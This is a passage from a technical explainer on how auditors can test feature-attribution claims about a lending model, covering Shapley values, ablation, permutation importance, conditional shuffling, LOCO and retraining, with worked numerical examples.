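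By this definition, marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with her. When features are continuous, such as income in pennies, a random sample of other people will almost never include anyone who shares one. A deep enough tree can put each of those people in a tiny leaf of their own and give them any output without changing the applicant's scores, so an auditor cannot use her scores to infer the model's decisions about them.

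A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* leaves, so it can't isolate an unlimited number of people. Shapley values are informative for such trees. The proof uses samples with more people than the tree has leaves, so how much this helps depends on the depth. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, while a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million. The definition is yes-or-no and doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, so Shapley values can count as informative for a deep tree while revealing very little.

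Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if their slopes are bounded, because the slope at one point may hold only in a tiny region around it. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slopes can change.

A counterfactual explanation is informative even for complicated models if it is the closest input with a different decision, because every closer input must then get the same decision as the original input. Most software uses a search that cannot guarantee finding the closest counterfactual. Without that guarantee, the counterfactual shows only the model's decision at one other input, unless the auditor knows that the model is simple.

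Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of Shapley explanations remains uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Their definition of "informative" counts only models that an auditor can exclude with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely, and that kind of evidence is closer to what auditors use when they average SHAP scores.

### How one extra fact can settle the matter

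The results for trees assume continuous features. The lender's two features are yes-or-no, so other applicants often share a value with the one being explained, and the scores restrict the model more. Under F, the applicant with a high income in the first district has a prediction of 10 and marginal scores of 5 for income and 0 for postcode. Another model produces the same prediction and the same scores for her:

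| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁ = 0** | −2 | 9 |
| **X₁ = 1** | 19 | 10 |

This model depends heavily on postcode, and among high-income people it favours the second district by nine points. An auditor who has only the attribution cannot rule out this model.

Suppose the lender's documentation establishes that every output lies between 0 and 10. The gap between the income and postcode scores is always half the difference between *f*(1, 0) and *f*(0, 1), where income comes first in the brackets. A gap of 5 therefore requires *f*(1, 0) = 10 and *f*(0, 1) = 0. The average output must be 5, so *f*(0, 0) = 0. Only F fits these values, so the auditor can conclude from a single attribution and the output range that the model ignores postcode.

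Günther and colleagues similarly conclude that a provider should supply information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. The recipient needs to know the limit on the model's depth or slopes, because someone who has not been told that a model is simple cannot distinguish it from a complex one. They consider informativeness a minimum requirement and do not claim that every informative explanation is useful. They also do not reject using explanations to explore data or find bugs, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm.

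### Advice for a refused applicant

A rejected applicant wants to know which way to change her features. An attribution method is "recourse sensitive" if it points her towards a good enough result whenever she can reach one by changing her features a limited amount. It is robust if nearly identical people get nearly identical attributions. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for almost any goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

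The function *f*(*x*) = *x*² shows the conflict. Suppose each person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move *x* by at most 2. Someone below −0.75 can succeed only by moving left, so their attribution must be negative, while someone above 0.75 can succeed only by moving right, so theirs must be positive. If the attribution changes continuously with *x*, it must be zero for someone in between. That person could succeed by moving either way, but an attribution of zero doesn't indicate a direction.

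SmoothGrad is robust, but it fails at exactly that point because its score here is 2*x*, which is 0 at *x* = 0. Integrated Gradients can point the wrong way. For *f*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²) with a baseline of 0, its score is negative everywhere except at *x* = 0, which suggests moving left. But a person far enough to the right can lower the output only by moving further right.

Fokkema and colleagues tested a photo checker that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected portrait, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave them all a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive score. Brightening or darkening every pixel equally does not change the contrast, so none of these attributions would have helped the person get a photo accepted.

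Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this result applies to all attribution methods, including LIME and gradients. It also covers counterfactual explanations, which always give a usable direction if they find the closest good result. For some models, their advice must therefore change abruptly between similar applicants. An auditor should not assume that a method is faulty because two such applicants got opposite advice, since both pieces of advice may be right.

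The conflict disappears for some models. In a yes-or-no decision where applicants can change any feature, the closest counterfactual gives usable directions that don't change abruptly between similar applicants if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Linear models meet this condition. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing several directions that would work instead of giving one. They would put usable advice ahead of robustness if a lender had to choose.

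### Sound inferences and their conditions

Some conclusions do follow from attributions, provided that the auditor can establish a condition that the scores themselves do not supply.

| Finding | What the auditor can conclude | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A marginal Shapley score is not zero | The output depends on the feature for some inputs | The score is exact, or comes from sampled orderings |
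| A feature's marginal score is zero for every possible input | The output never depends on the feature | The inputs include combinations of values that do not occur in the data |
| A score from a linear model | How the output responds to any change in the feature | The model is linear, and the applicant's value differs from the average |
| Scores from an additive model | How the output responds to changes in the feature | The scores cover the relevant values, and the response does not jump between them |
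| A gradient | Roughly how the output responds to a limited change | There is a known limit on how fast the slope changes |

If the auditor estimates scores by sampling orderings, a nonzero estimate shows that the model uses the feature, just as a nonzero exact score would. Inserting the value of an unused feature never changes the output, so every sampled contribution is exactly zero. KernelSHAP is less reliable here, because a regression on a sample of coalitions can give an unused feature a small score by chance.

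An attribution allows an auditor to draw conclusions about the model but not about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give scores to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose some applicants' bank balances include money that a relative has lent them for the week, and the size of these loans is unrelated to repayment. A good model would subtract the loan from the balance to find the applicant's own savings. The loan then gets a negative score, and the auditor can correctly report that the model uses it, but not that people with such loans repay less often.

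A score of zero in one case does not show that a model ignores the feature. In the table of outputs from −2 to 19, postcode scores 0 for the applicant in the first district but +4 for someone with the same income in the second. Even a score of zero in every real case may not be enough. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model with two features whose real cases all lie on a ring. One feature has a marginal score of zero everywhere on the ring, although the output there clearly depends on it. The SHAP calculation also uses inputs off the ring, and the researchers chose the model's outputs for those inputs to cancel the feature's effect.

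They also proved that the inference is sound if the auditor checks the unreal combinations too. If a feature scores zero for every possible combination of the values that each feature takes, the output does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations. F passes this check because postcode scores zero for all four types of applicant.

When a model has many features, nobody can check every combination, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column of the data independently, computing SHAP scores on the shuffled rows, and averaging their absolute values. If a feature's average is small, removing it has little effect on predictions for rows shuffled this way. This guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, however badly it approximates the true Shapley values. The guarantee covers only the average effect, so removing the feature could still have a large effect on a small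 group.

In a linear model, the auditor can recover a feature's coefficient by dividing its marginal score by the distance of the feature's value from its average. For income under F, the coefficient is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10.

An additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, with no interactions between features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that marginal Shapley values recover these curves. If *g*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*, then

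φⱼ(*x*) = *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − E[*g*ⱼ(*X*ⱼ)].

Each score is the height of the curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. This holds even when the features are related, whereas conditional Shapley values recover the curves only if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model and ran the standard KernelSHAP software on it. The scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

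The proof is compatible with Günther and colleagues' finding that Shapley values are uninformative even for additive models if the curves are trees of unlimited depth. One applicant's score gives the height of the curve at her income, but if the curve can jump anywhere, an auditor cannot infer its height at an income £1 higher. An auditor who wants to predict the effect of a raise needs scores at several incomes and some assurance that the curve does not jump between them.

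A gradient lets an auditor forecast the effect of a large change in an input only if the auditor knows a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the output rises by 2 points for each extra £1,000 of income, and this slope changes by at most 0.1 for every further £1,000. If income rises by £10,000, the straight-line forecast is 20 points and the error is at most ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5 points, so the output must rise by 15 to 25 points.

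The auditor usually has to establish these conditions from the model's internals or documentation. The auditor can read the depth of a single decision tree from its file. For an ensemble, the depth of each tree is not enough, because hundreds of shallow trees can add up to a complicated function. But if every tree has only one split, each tree uses only one feature, so the ensemble is additive. A classifier of this kind is normally additive in its log-odds, not its probabilities, so the auditor should explain the log-odds.

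An auditor who can only query a model can disprove that it is additive but cannot prove that it is. In an additive model, two applicants with the same income must have equal exact marginal scores for income. If their estimated scores differ by more than the sampling error, income interacts with another feature, and she cannot use a single curve of score against income to forecast the effect of a raise.

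## Testing a finding by ablating the feature in the trained model

An auditor who suspects that a model uses postcode can change the postcode and run the model again. Such tests need only query access to the model and, in some cases, a sample of the data. They range from editing one value in one record to replacing groups of features across a dataset.

### Changing one feature for one case

The simplest test is a sweep. The auditor copies one applicant's record many times, gives feature *j* a different value in each copy, and plots the outputs:

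ICEⱼ(*t*) = *f*(*t*, *x*₋ⱼ),

where *t* is the new value and *x*₋ⱼ stands for the applicant's other features. Statisticians call the plot an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It shows what the model would do with this applicant if only feature *j* changed. The experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* used sweeps as the correct answers for judging SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Each sweep had 20 copies of a case, with the feature spread evenly across a tenth of its range on either side.

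The average of these curves over all applicants is the partial dependence curve. It describes the model as a whole, but it can be flat even if the feature affects every applicant's prediction, because a rise for half the applicants can cancel a fall for the other half. An auditor should therefore look at the individual curves too.

Occlusion compares the prediction with a single alternative, in which a reference value replaces the actual one:

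Δⱼ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′ⱼ, *x*₋ⱼ).

The auditor can slide a grey patch across an image and record how much the output falls at each position. For the applicant with a high income in the first district, changing income to 0 lowers F's output from 10 to 0, and changing postcode has no effect. For G the results are reversed. Any change in the output proves that the model depends on the feature, but an unchanged output proves little if the feature has many possible values, because an untested value might still change it.

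### How many queries are enough

For questions about a model's behaviour near a case, Bilodeau and colleagues set out a procedure of repeated queries that, unlike attributions, comes with a guarantee. To test whether a feature affects the output for one case, the auditor:

1. Chooses how far the feature may rise above its actual value, δ, and the smallest change in output that matters, ε.
2. Draws *n* values at random from that range.
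3. Runs the model on each value, with the other features fixed.
4. Reports that the output depends on the feature if any output differs from the original.

This test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity depends on knowing a limit *L* on how steeply the output can change. If the output changes by ε at some point, it must also differ from the original at every point less than ε/*L* away. That stretch has length 2ε/*L*, so each query lands in it with probability 2ε/(*L*δ), and

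sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

When the auditor varies *p* features together, the probability for each query falls to (2ε/(*L*δ))ᵖ. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that contain a watermark, with *L* = 1, a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output. They estimate that 90% sensitivity would take roughly 20,000 queries. Testing one feature with the same settings would take five.

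These figures assume that the whole stretch lies inside the range. If the largest change is at the end of the range, half the stretch lies outside it, and one feature needs 11 queries. Ten features with the largest change in a corner need more than 22 million. An evenly spaced grid avoids this problem. With these settings, three values per feature are close enough together to catch any change of 1%, so one feature needs three queries and ten features need 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The query count still grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no choice of queries avoids this in the worst case.

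An auditor cannot establish the limit *L* from queries alone. Decision trees have no such limit, but an auditor with the model file can read their split points. For a yes-or-no feature, such as postcode in the lending example, two queries, one with each value, show whether the feature changes the model's output for one applicant.

### Shuffling a feature across the dataset

To test a feature's effect on the model as a whole, the auditor can shuffle its values among the cases. Leo Breiman introduced this measure, permutation importance, in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees. It is the average rise in error:

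PIⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x̃*ᵢ)) − ℓ(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)) ],

where *x̃*ᵢ is case *i* with its shuffled value of feature *j*, *y*ᵢ is the label, and ℓ measures error, for example by squaring the difference. The result shows how much the model's accuracy relies on the feature.

An auditor who wants to know whether the outputs depend on the feature can ignore the labels and measure the change in output:

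Dⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *f*(*x̃*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ) ]².

Shuffling a feature can change a model's outputs without changing its average error. Suppose a lender's model adds 3 points to an otherwise perfect score whenever a coin lands heads. Shuffling the coin flips changes about half the scores but leaves the average error the same. An audit for forbidden features should therefore measure changes in output. The formula squares these changes, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the population version of this measure is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. In a finite sample, the auditor can still miss an effect that appears only for rare combinations of values.

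Model F predicts repayment perfectly. When the auditor shuffles income, half the applicants get a different income, and each of them adds a squared error of 100, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 50. With 1,000 applicants, a single shuffle will usually give between 47 and 53, so she should average several shuffles. Shuffling postcode doesn't change F's error. Model G starts with an error of 10, because income and postcode disagree for 10% of applicants. Shuffling postcode raises G's error to 50, so postcode's permutation importance is 40.

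### Errors from unusual combinations

Like marginal filling-in, shuffling breaks the link between features. In the lender's data, 10% of applicants have either a high income and the second district's postcode or a low income and the first district's. After shuffling, 50% do, so half the cases used to test the model have combinations that are rare in the data. These combinations account for an even larger share of income's score under F, where 45 of the 50 points of error come from applicants whose income and postcode matched before the shuffle but not after.

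This causes no trouble with F and G, whose formulas are known, but a trained model has to extrapolate to such combinations. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

The researchers measured the effect in a simulation with ten features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had equal weights, and features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9. When the researchers trained random forests and neural networks and shuffled each feature, features 1 and 2 ranked above the three others with the same weight. They often ranked above feature 9 too, even though feature 9's weight was 20% larger. With linear models, the features ranked in the correct order.

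A smaller experiment explains the result for forests. The outcome depended only on *x*₁, but *x*₂ was closely correlated with *x*₁. Almost no training cases had a high *x*₁ and a low *x*₂, so for such inputs each tree used an average of cases from a neighbouring region, where both features might be high or both might be low. The forest's output for these inputs therefore depended on *x*₂ as well. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data gave widely varying outputs for these inputs.

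Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the process that generated the data, and they distinguish this from a "model audit", in which the analyst only describes a fixed model. The forest does respond to *x*₂ in the empty region, so an auditor can correctly report that the forest uses *x*₂. She would be wrong to report that *x*₂ affects the outcome, and she can learn little from the size of the score about how the forest treats ordinary cases.

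The measured effect of ablating a feature can be absurdly large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, and it predicted new cases well. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the mean squared error by about 220, whereas predicting the average price for every entry would give an error of only about 84. SHAP had the same problem. For an entry with a predicted value of 6, it gave the property tax rate a score of 448 because the calculation included outputs as low as −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

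### Shuffling among similar cases

Conditional shuffling swaps values only between cases that are alike in their other features. For the lender, this means shuffling income within each district and postcode within each income group. The share of mismatched pairs stays at 10%.

| Measure | F: income | F: postcode | G: income | G: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in error, ordinary shuffling | 50 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
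| Rise in error, conditional shuffling | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared change in output, ordinary shuffling | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Squared change in output, conditional shuffling | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Income's score under F falls from 50 to 18 because most people in a district have the same income, so shuffling changes few values. Unlike conditional Shapley values, conditional shuffling gives postcode a score of zero under F, because the model always receives the applicant's real income.

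G uses only postcode, yet conditional shuffling of postcode does not raise its error. Among people with the same income, postcode carries no information about repayment, so another person's postcode predicts just as well. An auditor can conclude that postcode adds no information beyond income, but not that G ignores postcode, as she could see from the change in its outputs.

With many features, few applicants match exactly, so the auditor has to model how the features are related. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale by rank and predict the chosen feature from the others. They shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions, and return the result to the original scale. The new data follow the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal. On the Boston data, this reduced ZN's score from about 220 to 0.72. A second method, based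 on "knockoffs" (artificial copies that preserve the relationships between features), reduced it only to 54, so the auditor should record which method she used. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, offers a fast method that assumes normality and handles only numerical features, and a slower one that also handles categories.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that conditional shuffling understates important features that are correlated with others. In a linear model with coefficient β, the squared change in output is

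2β² · Var(*X*ⱼ | the other features),

which for income under F is 2 × 100 × 0.09 = 18. The score shrinks as the correlation grows, even if the coefficient stays the same. An earlier version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* calls this the compensation effect and shows that conditional shuffling and retraining without the feature (LOCO) share it. Hooker and colleagues accept this as the price of avoiding extrapolation, while Zhu and Apley consider the understatement just as serious.

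Zhu and Apley's alternative makes small changes to a feature near real cases and adds up their effects along paths through the data. In their tests, it ranked features much as ordinary shuffling and Shapley values did when correlations were mild. Its rankings were more reliable when correlations were strong and the model extrapolated badly. It also took far less computation. Borgonovo and colleagues used Hooker and colleagues' simulation to test two simpler scores based on the same idea. One of them gave all five equally weighted features the same importance, whatever their correlation. Equal scores are correct if importance means a feature's weight in the model, but not if it means the information that only this feature supplies.

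An auditor can score a feature with both ordinary and conditional shuffling and compare the results. *TRIP* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test for scores inflated by extrapolation. In its simulation, two correlated features scored much higher with ordinary shuffling than with conditional shuffling, while independent features scored about the same with both. A large gap means that the size of the ordinary score is unreliable, but it does not refute a finding that the model uses the feature.

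### Missingness bias

Replacement values can be even less realistic in images and text, where analysts often use black patches or a placeholder word. These can bias the model towards one answer, whatever they cover. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly labels a brain scan as showing a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An occlusion test would therefore wrongly identify those parts as evidence of a tumour.

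They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random ablation:

bias = Σ_c *q*(*c*) ln[ *q*(*c*) / *p*(*c*) ],

where *p*(*c*) is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q*(*c*) is the share of ablated inputs. If a model labels half the original scans as tumours but only a fifth of the ablated ones, the bias is about 0.19. It is zero if the shares stay the same.

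Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores that are converted into probabilities. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each class. The researchers fit the matrix and constants so that the corrected prediction for an ablated input matches the model's prediction for the original input. They recommend a separate adjustment for each proportion of missing features.

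MCal was tested on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. It often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning the whole model on ablated inputs or changing its architecture did. A single adjustment for all proportions usually did worse than fine-tuning. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest after the correction better preserved the model's confidence when only those features were kept. A model's built-in handling of missing values can increase the bias, as it did for XGBoost, a common tree-based model, on two of the three tabular datasets.

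MCal requires access to logits, which many commercial services do not provide. Its aim is also questionable for an audit, because it fits the adjustment to the original label even when a patch covers the tumour itself and a change to "healthy" is reasonable. This may hide a real dependence. The corrected model also differs from the one the developer deployed. An auditor should therefore report the uncorrected results as well. She can also place the same patch over areas she knows are irrelevant, and try several fill colours, to find out how much of the effect comes from the patch.

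### Ablating features together

Testing one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate one another. Suppose a model outputs 10 if either income or postcode is 1, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both set to 1, changing only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 10, while changing both lowers it to 0.

The same thing happens across a dataset. Suppose a model adds 1 point for each of ten columns that record the applicant's district in different forms. Shuffling one column changes half the scores by 1 point, for a mean squared change of 0.5. Shuffling all ten together, so that each applicant receives another person's complete set, changes half the scores by 10 points, for a mean squared change of 50, while the ten separate results add up to only 5. Conditional shuffling of any one column would give 0, because the other nine determine its value.

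To ablate a group *S*, the auditor applies the same formulas but replaces every feature in *S* at once. For two features, she can measure how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones:

Iⱼₖ = Δⱼₖ − Δⱼ − Δₖ.

In the model where either feature is enough, this is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10. If the model requires both features to be 1, changing either or both lowers the output by 10, so the result is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10.

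Thirty features form 435 pairs and more than a billion groups, so an auditor cannot test every group. The auditor can start with groups of features with a common meaning, such as those that reveal location, and add features strongly correlated with them. Replacing a group's values with those of one real person keeps the combination within the group realistic, although it may clash with the other features in the record being changed.

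### When to use ablation and when to use attribution

Ablating each of *d* features for one case takes *d* + 1 queries. A sampled Shapley calculation takes the same number for a single ordering, and it needs many orderings. Shuffling takes more queries than ablation, about 201,000 for 20 features, 1,000 cases and ten shuffles of each feature. For an image with thousands of pixels, gradient methods are much faster than either.

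Attribution is therefore useful for finding candidates among many features, and ablation is useful for testing them. The auditor should run the tests on new cases, since the highest of several hundred noisy scores is likely to be high partly by luck. She should also test any feature that the law or the lender's policy forbids, regardless of its attribution score.

Shapley values have an advantage when features duplicate one another. In the model where either income or postcode is enough, they give each feature 5 points relative to an applicant with neither. They give the same values in the model that requires both, but ablating the features separately and then together distinguishes the two models.

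Claims based on ablation are also easier to check than attribution scores. A lender can check the claim "changing only the postcode lowered this applicant's score from 10 to 0" by repeating two queries to the model. An attribution such as "postcode contributed 5 points" means little unless the lender also knows the value function and the baseline.

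## Testing a finding by retraining without the feature

Shuffling postcode shows how much a finished model relies on it, but not whether the lender needs postcode, because a model trained without it might predict just as well from income. To find out, the auditor trains a new model without the postcode column and compares its errors with the original model's. She needs the training data and procedure, or a developer who will run the comparison for her.

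### Leaving one feature out

LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", is the rise in error when a model is retrained without one feature. For squared error,

LOCOⱼ = E[(*Y* − μ₋ⱼ(*X*))²] − E[(*Y* − μ(*X*))²],

where μ is the best possible prediction from all the features and μ₋ⱼ is the best possible prediction from all except *j*. Verdinelli and Wasserman note that this equals the average squared difference between the two predictions, E[(μ(*X*) − μ₋ⱼ(*X*))²]. Dividing it by the variance of *Y* gives the fall in R², the share of the variance that the features explain.

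In the lending example, income determines repayment exactly, so a model with both features has a mean squared error of 0. Without income, the best predictions are 9 for the first district and 1 for the second. They are wrong by 1 for 90% of applicants and by 9 for the other 10%, so the error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. Removing postcode instead leaves the error at 0. LOCO is therefore 9 for income and 0 for postcode, and dropping income lowers R² from 1 to 0.64.

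These figures are the same whether the developer delivered F, which uses only income, or G, which uses only postcode, because retraining is a test of the data and the learning procedure, not of the delivered model. The auditor should therefore retrain the full model too, and use that as the baseline. G has an error of 10, so if she compared it with the model retrained without income, dropping income would seem to reduce the error by 1. If retraining on both features keeps producing F when the developer delivered G, she should ask how the developer made G.

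To estimate LOCO from data, the auditor can use cross-fitting:

1. Split the data into, say, five blocks.
2. Set one block aside and train two models on the other four, one with feature *j* and one without.
3. Square the difference between the two models' predictions for each case in the held-out block.
4. Repeat for every block and average all the squared differences.

An approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus (1.96*s* + *c*)/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the squared differences and *c* is an extra margin. The margin is necessary because the usual normal approximation fails when the true LOCO is at or near zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no interval that is both valid everywhere and as narrow as possible near zero, so they use a wider one. They suggest setting *c* to the standard deviation of the outcome, though other constants would work.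 For the lender, *s* is 24 for income and *c* is 5, so with 1,000 applicants an estimate of 9 has an interval from about 7.4 to 10.6.

Another method, called HulC, needs no standard error. For 95% coverage, the auditor splits the data into six blocks and computes a separate estimate from each. The interval runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, widened by the same kind of extra margin.

Neither interval corrects for a model that fits badly. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the true coefficient was 5, but standard random forests underestimated it, and the error grew as the features became more correlated. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals largely fixed this. They advise reading the intervals as ranges for the procedure's average estimate, which may differ from the true importance.

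### Shapley values over retrained submodels

LOCO removes a feature only from the full set. The Shapley version also measures what the feature adds to every smaller set. Its value function *v*(*S*) is the variance explained by the best model trained only on the features in *S*. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that, for squared error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of the feature's LOCO scores across all these submodels.

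For the lender, income alone explains a variance of 25, postcode alone explains 16, and the two together explain 25. Income adds 25 if it is included first and 9 if it is included second, so its score is the average, 17. Postcode adds 16 if first and 0 if second, so its score is 8. The two scores sum to the total explained variance of 25.

The table shows these figures alongside the earlier results. The first two rows are in points and describe the high-income applicant in the first district. The other rows are in squared points and cover all applicants.

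| Measure | F: income, postcode | G: income, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Rise in error, ordinary shuffling | 50, 0 | 0, 40 |
| Rise in error, conditional shuffling | 18, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LOCO | 9, 0 | 9, 0 |
| Shapley values over retrained submodels | 17, 8 | 17, 8 |

An auditor who has only the last two rows cannot tell which model the lender uses. A LOCO of 0 for postcode means that the lender could predict equally well without postcode, but the delivered model may still rely on postcode alone.

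Income's LOCO of 9 is exactly half its conditional shuffling score of 18 under F. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) proves that this ratio always holds for squared error if the model makes the best possible predictions. The scores differ by a factor of two because shuffling compares two random values of the feature, while retraining compares one random value with an average. An auditor who cannot retrain could therefore estimate LOCO by halving the conditional shuffling score, but only if the delivered model is close to the best possible. With G, this estimate would be 0 for income instead of 9.

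### What correlation does to the scores

LOCO and the Shapley version disagree most when features share information. Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate this with a linear model,

*Y* = β*X*₁ + γ*X*₂ + … + γ*X*_d + noise,

where *X*₁ has a variance of 1. They consider four cases, in which either *X*₁ or the other features affect the outcome, and the features are either independent or identical copies of one another.

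| What affects the outcome | Relation between features | LOCO for *X*₁ | Shapley score for *X*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *X*₁ | Independent | β² | β² |
| Only *X*₁ | Identical | 0 | β²/*d* |
| Only the other features | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the other features | Identical | 0 | γ²(*d* − 1)²/*d* |

LOCO and the Shapley score both give sensible answers when features are independent. But if only *X*₁ matters and every other feature is a copy of it, LOCO is 0 because any copy can replace *X*₁. The Shapley score is also close to 0 when there are many copies. A reader of either score could wrongly conclude that the outcome does not depend on *X*₁.

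*X*₁ can get a large Shapley score even when only the other features are in the formula for the outcome. The preprint gives this score as γ²*d*², which cannot be right. Because the features are identical, the outcome is γ(*d* − 1) times any one of them, plus noise, and the explained variance is γ²(*d* − 1)². Whichever feature comes first explains all of it, so each gets an equal share, γ²(*d* − 1)²/*d*. With ten features and γ = 1, each gets 8.1 out of a total of 81, whereas the printed formula would give each 100. The preprint's general formula for linear models also gives the equal split. The correction does not affect the argument, since 8.1 is still a large score for a feature that is not in the formula for the outcome.

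Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a modified LOCO, which divides the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict:

modified LOCOⱼ = LOCOⱼ / E[(*X*ⱼ − E[*X*ⱼ | the other features])²].

In a linear model, this gives the square of the feature's coefficient, however strong the correlation. For income it is 9/0.09 = 100, the square of 10, and for postcode it is 0. If one feature is an exact copy of another, the result is 0/0, which is undefined. That is arguably correct, because no amount of such data could show which copy matters.

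In nonlinear models, correlation can still distort the modified score. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024) propose a further version, which is the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others. But calculating it requires predictions for combinations of features that rarely occur, so it has the same extrapolation problem as ordinary shuffling. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that the modified LOCO is the simplest and most reliable choice.

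Williamson and Feng (2020) argue for the Shapley version in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*. If two features are copies of each other and each predicts the outcome, LOCO gives both zero, while the Shapley version gives both the same positive score. A hospital deciding what to measure would make a serious mistake if it stopped collecting both features because each scored zero under LOCO.

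They tested their method on boosted trees and neural networks trained to predict deaths in hospital from 4,000 intensive-care records. The records had 37 features, including the lowest, average and highest values of measurements such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness. Their method's Shapley rankings for the two kinds of model had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for SHAP and 0.39 for LIME. A version of the coma score ranked first for both kinds of model, the average for the trees and the highest value for the networks.

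The higher agreement is expected from a measure of the data. It does not show that the SHAP scores were wrong, since the trees and the networks may have used the features differently. The confidence intervals for the Shapley scores were also wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that the Shapley version divides shared information among correlated features. They doubt that this solves the problem, because the Shapley version also credits features that only duplicate the important ones.

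If the lender might drop postcode, the ordinary LOCO score of 0 measures the resulting loss in accuracy, which the modified and Shapley scores do not. If the auditor wants to know how well postcode alone predicts repayment, she can train a model on that feature only. This model explains 16 of the 25. The Shapley score of 8 is the average of this 16 and the 0 that postcode adds to income, so it does not measure what postcode explains on its own either.

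When several columns carry the same information, the auditor should also retrain without all of them at once. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, repeatedly adding the feature most correlated with the group, and plotting LOCO as the group grows. A sharp rise shows that the group contains information the remaining features cannot replace.

### Different seeds and equally good models

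Because training usually involves random choices, a model's error varies from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.5. If the auditor trains five models with postcode and five without, the difference between the two average errors has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.32. If the average error is 0.3 higher without postcode, that is little evidence that postcode helps.

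Two models trained on the same features with different seeds make different predictions, so the average squared difference between their predictions is above zero. This inflates the squared-difference form of LOCO. The auditor can measure the difference due to seeds first and compare the LOCO result with it. The difference in error does not have this upward bias, although it can be negative by chance. Retraining with new seeds leaves the data unchanged, so she still needs a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of cases.

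Rankings need a separate check. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) develops tests of whether the top-ranked features and their order are stable despite the random sampling used to calculate the scores.

Even without random variation, many different models may predict about equally well. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Consider models that output

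10[(1 − *a*)*X*₁ + *aX*₂],

where *a* is the weight on postcode. F has *a* = 0 and G has *a* = 1. The error is 10*a*², so if the lender tolerates an error of 1, it could choose *a* = 0.32, and changing an applicant's postcode would then move her score by about 3.2 points. If income and postcode agreed for 99% of applicants instead of 90%, G itself would have an error of only 1. The two models would be almost equally accurate, yet one would ignore postcode and the other would use nothing else.

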